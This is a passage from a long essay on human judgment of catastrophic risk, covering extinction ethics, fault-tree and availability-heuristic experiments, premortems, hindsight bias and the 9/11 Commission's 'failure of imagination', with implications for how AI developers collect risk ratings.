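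In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave an influential argument for counting future people whoever they turn out to be. Suppose a policy makes life worse two centuries from now but also changes who meets whom, so that different people are born. Those people would not have existed under any other policy, so it has not made any of them worse off, yet it still seems bad. Parfit concluded that we need a principle about the quality and quantity of lives, rather than about what is good or bad for the particular people our actions affect. Such a principle makes it natural to count the future lives that extinction would prevent as a loss. But Parfit admitted that he had not found a version without unacceptable implications, such as that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

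Defenders of the other view say that a loss has to be a loss for somebody. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, discusses Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that makes everyone alive happier but infertile. Roberts defends the principle that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this principle, a miserable child's suffering counts against creating the child, but the happiness that an unborn child misses does not count against leaving the child uncreated, because the child never exists in that outcome. Roberts concludes that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival when other things are equal.

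*What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2020) reaches a related conclusion from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. It argues that extinction can be wrong because of the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people, but not because future people would never exist. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) disputes the underlying assumption that people who will never exist can have no claim on us.

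The public does not seem to hold an equivalence view consistently. Participants in the studies by Coleman and colleagues tended to consider extinction bad even if it involved no suffering, and the reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Population ethical intuitions* that people considered it good to create new happy people. However, Bruers (2025) cautions in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys.

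This suggests that some people who chose the first difference made a mistake by their own standards, because they cared about the future but forgot to consider it. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of resisting their first intuition were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That is weak evidence that reflection leads to this answer, since the test measured a general habit rather than how carefully people had thought about extinction. Scope insensitivity could also have produced the common answer, if 6.4 billion deaths already felt about as bad as anything could.

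Other people may have had low expectations of the future. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that extinction is bad because of the good lives it prevents, so extinction would be better than an endless future of misery. A pessimist can agree with this and still choose the first difference. The pessimist and an optimist disagree about facts, and they would stop disagreeing if they came to expect the same future.

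### What the rating measures

After the 80% catastrophe, 1.6 billion survivors could say whether it was as bad as they had expected, but after extinction nobody could, and no AI developer would be left to retrain the system. An observer from another planet could learn how people had died and how much they had suffered, but could not learn by watching whether people who were never born had lost anything.

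Held-out ratings of the same description can't show whether the original ratings were right either. Both sets of ratings measure how a particular group responds to a particular wording, which depends on what the wording brings to mind, what the raters expect of the future and what they value. A developer who used the basic version would conclude that most British people do not find extinction uniquely bad, while the same population would appear evenly split if the developer included the reminder.

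A developer could separate these parts with more careful questions that remind every rater of both the victims and the future, state how good the future would be, and ask separately whether it matters that future people would never exist. This would correct some mistakes, but raters would still disagree about values, and the developer would still have to turn that disagreement into a number.

Suppose 77 of 100 raters count only deaths and consider extinction 1.25 times as bad as the 80% catastrophe, while 23 accept Sagan's figure and consider it 78,000 times as bad. The median rating is 1.25, the same as if all 100 had counted only deaths. The mean is about 18,000, almost entirely because of the 23 who accept Sagan's figure. A system that learned the median would accept up to a 0.8% chance of extinction to avoid a 1% chance of the 80% catastrophe, while one that learned the mean would accept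 at most about a 1 in 1.8 million chance.

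## Estimating risks from a list of possible failures

The extinction surveys mainly measured how bad people thought an outcome would be. Engineers and risk analysts also need to know how likely each outcome is, and they often ask people to rate a list of possible failures, ending with "other" for everything not listed. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people rate that last entry sensibly. They chose a failure that most drivers have experienced, a car that won't start, so people will probably do no better at rating an unfamiliar disaster.

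### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw one when a failure is too rare for them to count cases, as with a serious accident in a new type of nuclear reactor. The psychologists' tree for a car that won't start had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by this failure and divided them among the branches. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three main branches removed. All of them read instructions saying that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

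*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports these averages. The last column is the sum of what people who saw the full tree assigned to "other" and to the branches missing from the pruned tree.

| Who answered | Branches removed | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
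| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People who saw branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief assigned them a total of 39%. Students whose list left out those branches should therefore have added 39 percentage points to "other". They added only 6 and spread the rest over the branches they did see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

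The mechanics had worked in the trade for about 15 years on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which is a little harsh because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still left out more than half of the share they would have given the missing branches in the full diagram. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree, but did not adjust for it completely.

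Forgetting is not the only possible explanation for these answers. A student who sees no branch for the starting system may remember that starter motors fail but count those failures as battery problems. A second experiment counts against this explanation, because people who saw a diagram with branches removed also judged that cars fail to start less often overall, and moving a cause to another branch would not change the total. Participants may also have assumed that the diagram included all the common causes. That assumption is reasonable, but a rater who trusts an incomplete list gives the same wrong estimates as one who forgets what is missing.

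People who saw only the heading of a branch estimated its share about as well as people who saw everything under it. Someone writing a list of AI risks should therefore include a broad heading for a vague danger before adding more examples of a familiar one.

The experiment also tests Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. In the chemical plant example, the engineers listed accidents with an expected harm of 11 and missed a gas release with an expected harm of another 50, so the true total was 61. If they added an "other" row and recovered 16% of the missing harm, as the students did with the missing causes, their estimate would rise to 19. At the mechanics' rate, it would rise to about 31.

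Even this is optimistic, since drivers could have remembered the missing causes of a starting failure if they had tried. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. If an analyst had given each system its own branch and a 1% chance of failing, multiplying the five chances would have given a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing them all. That figure is meaningless if the tree has no branch for a fire that reaches every cable.

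### Judging causes of death

The usual explanation for these results is the availability heuristic. A diagram brings its branches to mind, so they seem more common than causes people have to think of themselves. The best-known evidence for the heuristic in risk judgments comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978). They gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more.

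Most people could usually pick the more common of two causes of death if it was at least twice as common as the other, but they still made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes, and the students' average answer was that accidents were 25 times as common. Asthma killed over 900 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but participants judged it only slightly more common.

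In another experiment, participants estimated how many people die from each cause each year. Barbara Combs and Slovic followed up in 1979 by examining issues of two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, from alternate months of a year. The table shows some of the results.

| Cause of death | Deaths per year in the United States | Participants' estimate | Articles in the two newspapers |
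|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 | 0 |
| Tornado | 99 | 564 | 21 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 528 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 2,848 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 1 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 17 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 23,599 | 71 |

Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but people's estimates of the two death tolls differed by a factor of only about 130. People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so their frequency estimates spanned too narrow a range, much like ratings of severity.

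Participants also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes of death than for less dramatic ones of similar frequency. They thought homicide killed about twice as many people as emphysema, which actually killed more, but their estimate for homicide was still far below the true number. When psychologists say that people in this study overestimated homicide, they mean that the estimate was higher than the general trend in participants' estimates would predict for a cause that common.

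The two newspapers had similar priorities and ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths the newspapers reported for each cause correlated at about 0.70 with participants' estimates, and more strongly after the researchers controlled for the true death tolls. Slovic and colleagues note that the influence could run in either direction, since editors may print what readers already worry about.

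Lichtenstein and colleagues told some participants about these biases and asked them to avoid them, but the warning didn't help. Participants also didn't know which of their answers were wrong. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common cause, they were right only 73% of the time. A developer who asked raters how sure they were and gave confident answers more weight in training would keep many of the errors.

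However, the claim that newspapers distort people's estimates has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed the 1978 data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated dramatic deaths relative to quiet ones only in the original American data. The combined data favored no such difference by about seven to one. Estimates were more closely related to how many cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. This fits a more selective version of the availability heuristic, in which people discount examples they know come from the news.

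Pachur compared the order in which people ranked causes, so the analysis isn't evidence against the compression of their numerical estimates. It is reassuring about ordinary risks, which people can judge fairly well by recalling cases among people they know. But people who estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster have no such cases to recall, and may have to rely on the news and fiction that they would otherwise discount.

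Experience can also mislead people about disasters that do recur. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates described residents of flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from the largest flood they remembered, and Kates blamed much of the difficulty of improving flood control on people's inability to picture a flood that had never happened. Investigators later found a similar failure of imagination behind the September 11 attacks. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged so much building on the flood plain that average yearly losses went up.

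### When detail makes a risk look larger

Describing more scenarios to make up for missing ones can cause the opposite error, leading people to overestimate the risk. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility that a new organism might escape from a laboratory. They soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity and people began to treat hypothetical dangers as real ones. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in salt by going through all the improbable ways it could leak. The audience may leave surprised by how many things could go wrong.

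The same effect appears in experiments with much less frightening events. For a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did, though imagining it had given them no new information.

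Detail has a similar effect even when it makes an event less probable. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. A second group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. Any flood like that would also count for the first group, so the second group's estimate should have been lower. The first group's average was 2.2%, and the second group's was 3.1%. Professional forecasters made the same mistake when asked about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They thought it more than three times as likely when the question included a Soviet invasion of Poland. A cause makes the story easier to believe, and people seem to judge the story instead of counting the ways the event could happen.

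Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account in 1994, which they called support theory. On this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. The judged probability that description A is true rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A₁ and A₂ are separate possibilities that together make up A, the theory assumes that

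s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Splitting an event into its parts tends to raise the total probability people give it, because each part reminds them of evidence they would otherwise overlook. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. About nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so splitting made the estimate more accurate in this case.

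The theory also explains how people judged the reasons a car might not start. "All other problems" has less support than the starting system, the ignition and mischief have when they are named. When Fischhoff and his coauthors presented one set of problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to that set.

Whoever writes a list therefore influences how much total risk people see in it. If the 18 AI risks to which Saeri and colleagues' panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the chance implied by the panel's answers is lower, but support theory predicts that the panel would have given a smaller figure if the researchers had asked one question about any AI catastrophe. The errors in the car experiment were easy to find because the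 shares had to add up to 100. Probabilities of different catastrophes have no required total, so an analyst can't tell from the answers alone whether a list was too short or too finely divided. Writing AI scenarios systematically makes it less likely that a list leaves out possible failures, but it doesn't make an inflated total less likely.

The wording of a question can matter more than the length of a list. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how many of every 100,000 flu patients die, and the average answer was 393. Others were told that 80 million Americans catch flu in a normal year and estimated the total number of deaths. Their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000, so the wording changed the estimate by a factor of more than 60. The actual rate was 1 per 100,000.

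### Reading about a rare event or sampling it

Reading that a disaster has a 10% chance teaches a person something different from watching a system run. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared these two ways of learning about risk in 2004. Half of their participants read the possible outcomes and probabilities of two gambles. The other half weren't given this information, but could try each gamble as often as they liked, without winning or losing money, before making one choice that counted.

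One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 (an average loss of 3.2). The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the people who had read the probabilities, but only 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes. The readers acted as if the large loss were more likely than it was. The samplers acted as if it were less likely, partly because they typically tried the two options only about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

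Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed this difference in a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples explained most of the difference, but some remained even when people had seen each outcome about as often as its probability implied. Its size also depended on the kind of choice, including whether one option was safe.

Developers' choice of raters can affect how much weight rare disasters receive. An operator who has run a system for a year without an accident may underweight them, while an outsider who reads a list of accidents with their probabilities may overweight them. Averaging the two judgments will not reliably give the right weight, because the errors come from different sources and may not be equally large.

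A description can also make a rare event look negligible if it covers too short a period. According to Slovic and colleagues, about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so going without a seat belt on a single trip seems harmless. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed rises to 1% and the chance of a disabling injury to 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered these lifetime figures were more favorable toward seat belts. Raters who judge one AI response at a time are like someone considering a single trip. A failure that happens once in a million conversations seems negligible to them, but a system that holds a million conversations a day will produce it about once a day.

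### Supposing that the plan has already failed

The best-known method for helping people find missing scenarios is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in 2007. A leader briefs a team on a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the team has recorded them all, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

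The evidence for the premortem is thin, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. Klein's original article cited one experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. They counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the extra ones may have been worthless. Klein nevertheless wrote that the technique improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%.

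Later studies have mostly measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons, did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not differ significantly from a control group. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

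Lower confidence is poor evidence that the method works. Carroll's participants also changed their expectations after imagining an outcome, even though they had learned nothing new. A premortem could lower confidence in a good plan just as much as in a bad one. Asking students about a hypothetical plan can't show whether their new confidence is more accurate.

A 2016 experiment that Collins also reviews is more informative. Donald Gallop and his coauthors asked 101 experienced program managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes and used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The researchers based the task on a real project, so they knew which serious problems its planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams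 found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the problems that had surprised the real planners.

This experiment comes closest to showing that a premortem can fill gaps in a list, because the researchers could check the answers against what had gone wrong. But it is a single study with roughly 20 teams, and experienced engineers could recognize the torpedo's problems. It doesn't show whether the method would help a team foresee a failure outside anyone's experience.

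Finding more reasons for failure can also lead people to shift blame away from themselves. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people attributed more of their imagined failures to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. AI developers who did a premortem on their own system might similarly blame reckless users and hostile governments before their own training methods.

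Even when teams trace problems to themselves, they don't necessarily act on them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams that did premortems early in a year-long project. The teams thought of an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons involved games that were too complicated, such as those with too many levels, but few teams scaled back their designs.

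## Imagining the September 11 attacks beforehand

Some American officials imagined suicide hijackings beforehand but mostly did not act on the idea, much as the game developers who did premortems found problems and mostly left their designs alone. On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. The 9/11 Commission investigated why nobody had prevented the attacks. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, blames failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination became the best known, although the commission also found that several officials had imagined an attack of this kind.

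### What officials had imagined

There were signs before the attacks that terrorists may have considered crashing planes into buildings. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In early 1995 a bomb plotter told the Philippine authorities that he and Ramzi Yousef, who had organized the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but could not corroborate the report.

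Several officials also worked out scenarios of their own.

| Who | Scenario | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, in a 1998 exercise | Terrorists load a Learjet with explosives and fly it toward a target in Washington | The military could send fighters but had no mechanism for getting the president's rules for using them |
| Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in 1999 | Osama bin Laden's followers carry out a suicide hijacking | The analysts judged it unlikely |
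| Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace | A hijacked airliner from overseas crashes into the Pentagon | They dropped it from an exercise as unrealistic and a distraction from a war in Korea |
| A Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative | The government has to decide whether to shoot down an American aircraft | He analyzed the legal issues |

The intelligence agencies also gave a broader warning in July 1995, when they predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. Their 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda, and they completed no other national estimate on terrorism before September 11. A commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore consulted experts widely after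 an airliner crashed in 1996, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings.

Clarke said his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings. Even Clarke's scenario had explosives on board, whereas the hijackers needed only the planes and their fuel.

### Why the scenario got a low rating

The FAA's analysts considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking but underestimated its probability. They assumed that al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to trade hostages for imprisoned extremists, and wrote that a suicide hijacking "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue". A suicide hijacking would indeed be unlikely if the hijackers wanted to negotiate, but the CIA wrote no analysis of hijacking scenarios that could have tested that assumption.

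The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 4* describes how flight crews were trained on the same assumption, that hijackers would make demands and would not plan to die. The "Common Strategy" taught crews to delay and, if necessary, accommodate hijackers. Experience supported this approach, since longer hijackings had been more likely to end peacefully. The passengers on the fourth plane gave up the assumption within half an hour of the hijacking, after people on the phone told them what had happened in New York.

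According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner in over a decade, and many officials took this as proof that checkpoint screening worked, although auditors had repeatedly found serious weaknesses in it. In a presentation it gave to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, the FAA raised the possibility of suicide hijacking but discounted it because there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

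Bombs had killed many more people than hijackings, so the FAA concentrated on bombs. When a prescreening program flagged a passenger as a possible threat, the airline had to take precautions only with the passenger's checked bags. On September 11 the airlines selected nine of the nineteen hijackers for extra scrutiny, seven through the program and two because of inadequate identification. The rules did not require an additional search of their bodies or hand luggage, and all nine boarded.

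Officials also underestimated severity. Before September 11, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before the attacks, Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that one school of thought implicitly treated the network as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, killing as many people as died on September 11 would have taken 225 to 300 years. Clarke disagreed with that school, but the attack he asked Rice to imagine killed "hundreds", not thousands.

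A scenario with low enough ratings has almost as little influence as an unlisted one. Suppose an analyst in 2000 had given suicide hijackings a 0.1% chance per year and a toll of 300 deaths, which adds 0.3 deaths per year to the expected harm. A 5% annual chance of another bombing like that of Pan Am Flight 103, which killed 270 people in 1988, would have added 13.5. A system that allocated money by these figures would have spent nearly all of it on detecting explosives.

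### The steps nobody took

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, American intelligence agencies spent decades developing ways to prevent another surprise attack. The 9/11 Commission summarized their methods in four steps and checked whether anyone had applied them to attacks using aircraft.

1. **Work out how an enemy might attack.** The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not analyze how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commissioners believed that this analysis would soon have identified a major obstacle for the terrorists, which was finding a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet.
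2. **Choose telltale indicators.** The Center chose none for this kind of attack. One could have been a suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator.
3. **Collect intelligence on the indicators.** Nobody told the agencies to look for them. In July 2001 an FBI agent reported that potential terrorists in Arizona might be interested in aircraft training. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. Top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warnings.
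4. **Prepare defenses.** Neither intelligence nor aviation officials analyzed the defenses as a whole. A serious review could have suggested searching flagged passengers, strengthening cockpit doors and training crews for a different kind of hijacking.

The agencies did apply such methods to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They therefore knew how to use the methods, but used them mainly for weapons they already associated with catastrophe.

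The commissioners concluded that the government had to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". They thought that having an expert who could imagine the attack was not enough, since Clarke and others had imagined it without much effect. Someone also had to be responsible for taking a scenario through all four steps.

"Failure of imagination" can mean that nobody conceived of a disaster or that nobody treated it as a real possibility. The commissioners' evidence supports only the second meaning. The FAA already had the right scenario, but its own analysts had rated it as unlikely. The agency needed a reason to investigate that scenario, and adding more scenarios would not have helped.

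### Pearl Harbor and the noise of false warnings

The classic objection to such criticism comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who argued in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor that a signal looks clear only after the disaster, when we know what it was a signal of. The History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* explains that American intelligence had identified Pearl Harbor as a potential target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made people less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The FAA's analysts made a similar mistake when they judged al-Qaeda's plans by what they considered a sensible way to achieve its goals.

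Clarke told the commissioners that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens or probably hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 warnings are about real plots, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Analysts who use the test will flag 9 real warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so more than 99% of the warnings they pursue will be false.

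But in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the danger is "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". That describes the FAA's focus on bombs quite well. So much noise makes it easier to excuse an analyst who missed one report, but it does not explain why the agencies never decided which reports to look for.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced Fischhoff's research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. His 1975 experiments, which a medical journal reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), separated this effect from the facts of any particular disaster.

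He gave several hundred students in Israel descriptions, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. One was a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students did not learn the outcome. Others read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as true, so most of them read a false report. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the passage.

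Students who read no reported outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons across Fischhoff's four events, people rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

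Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 if they thought the British had won, 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 if they did not know. Moussaoui's flight lessons may likewise seem more revealing today because we know the attacks happened.

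Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. An investigator judging officials after a disaster faces the same task. Knowing the outcome could also bias hindsight feedback, in which raters judge an AI system's action after seeing its consequences.

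Replications of the study have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the original had low replicability, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists another failed attempt in 2024 to reproduce Fischhoff's 1975 results. The bias is probably real, given the large successful replication, but its size in any given case is uncertain.

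### Whether the Commission's answer succeeds

The commissioners knew about this problem. They opened the chapter with Wohlstetter's remark about signals and asked whether insights that seem obvious now would have meant anything at the time. They answered that the methods for preventing surprise attacks did not fail, because the agencies had "not really tried" them.

This answers part of the objection well. In August 2001, an investigator who didn't know that a suicide hijacking was about to happen could still have checked whether the Center had a list of indicators for one. Indicators also reduce the problem of noise. Analysts couldn't have followed up 100,000 warnings about everything, but they could have asked for reports about suspected extremists learning to fly large jets.

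The reply is less convincing about what the methods would have achieved. The commissioners say that an analysis would soon have revealed the need for trained pilots, but they are estimating what people would have realized without knowing the outcome, as Fischhoff's students had to do. They also applied the four steps to the scenario that came true, whereas officials in 2000 would have needed separate indicators for attacks on power grids, sports arenas and the other targets in the 1995 estimate. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had acted on it immediately.

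In *…Operational Mayhem*, the aviation news site AVweb cites the criticism of the FAA for not requiring hardened cockpit doors as an example of a finding that benefits from hindsight. This is only partly fair, since the FAA's analysts had described suicide hijacking two years before the attacks. But hindsight does make it much easier to see that the doors were worth the money.

### Whether imagination was the real fault

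*The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Long and Rovner, 2005) criticized the Commission's approach to intelligence reform. The political scientist Amy Zegart offered a different diagnosis in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange with Rovner and Long. She blamed an "adaptation failure", meaning that the intelligence agencies had not adjusted to terrorism after the Cold War.

The most prominent reform was a new director of national intelligence with considerable power over the agencies' budgets and staff. Appointing a director does not by itself make anyone analyze a scenario or choose indicators for it. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, some of the changes were needed, but the main ones did not necessarily follow from the lessons of the attacks. Richard Posner, a judge who wrote a book on the reforms, thought the commissioners exaggerated the benefits of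 central control and neglected existing research on surprise attacks.

The commissioners could reply that they had also found a failure of management, and that central control is a natural response to agencies that do not share information. But central control does little to remedy the failure of imagination, and could even make it worse if one office's assumptions about what terrorists want spread to all the others.

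The failure of policy is also hard to separate from the failure of imagination. The commissioners observed that the government had put far more effort into containing Serbia in the 1990s than into fighting al-Qaeda, and that both presidents' advisers considered an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable. If officials expected dozens of deaths, their modest response was roughly proportionate. The commissioners therefore attributed part of the policy failure to judgments of severity, which seems right. Brookings' testimony to Congress, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, warned against relying on creativity alone, because intelligence work also depends on common sense, routine patrols and a sensible allocation of resources.

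### Imagined disasters that never happened

Investigators study September 11, Pearl Harbor and the Fukushima nuclear accident because they happened. This creates a selection problem, since investigators look for neglected warnings of these disasters but rarely count warnings of disasters that never happened.

Suppose officials write memos about 1,000 possible attacks, and five of these attacks happen over the next ten years. After each one, investigators find the memo that predicted it and conclude that officials foresaw the attack and should have acted. But only 0.5% of the memos came true. At $1 billion per scenario, preparing for all of them would cost $1 trillion, or $200 billion for each attack that happens. Investigators can't tell whether that would be money well spent by studying only the five attacks, because the answer depends on the other 995 memos.

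The earlier steps cost less than new defenses, but they still take people's time. The Counterterrorist Center's analytic group had 30 to 40 people, most of whom worked on intelligence collection issues. Getting about ten more analysts for a new strategic assessment branch counted as a major bureaucratic victory. The branch's chief started work on September 10, 2001. If 40 analysts divided 1,000 scenarios evenly, each would have 25.

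Comparing cases with different outcomes helps a little. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compared the weeks before the Japanese attack with those before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials discovered Soviet missiles before anyone used them. But she chose both cases because a crisis had occurred. A better test of foresight would check whether every scenario that people had rated in advance came true.

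Even a complete list would not show which disasters somebody had prevented. Al-Qaeda did not use a chemical or nuclear weapon on September 11, but we can't infer from that whether the agencies' work on those weapons helped or was unnecessary. If the FAA had strengthened cockpit doors in 2000 and the hijackers had given up, an auditor might well have listed the doors as an expensive precaution against something that never happened.

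## Calculating the Fukushima tsunami and setting it aside

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a far more exact description of the disaster that struck its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant than the rough ideas American officials had before September 11 of how an attack with aircraft might unfold. Almost three years before the accident, engineers calculated that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.707 meters, and their managers asked for more research.

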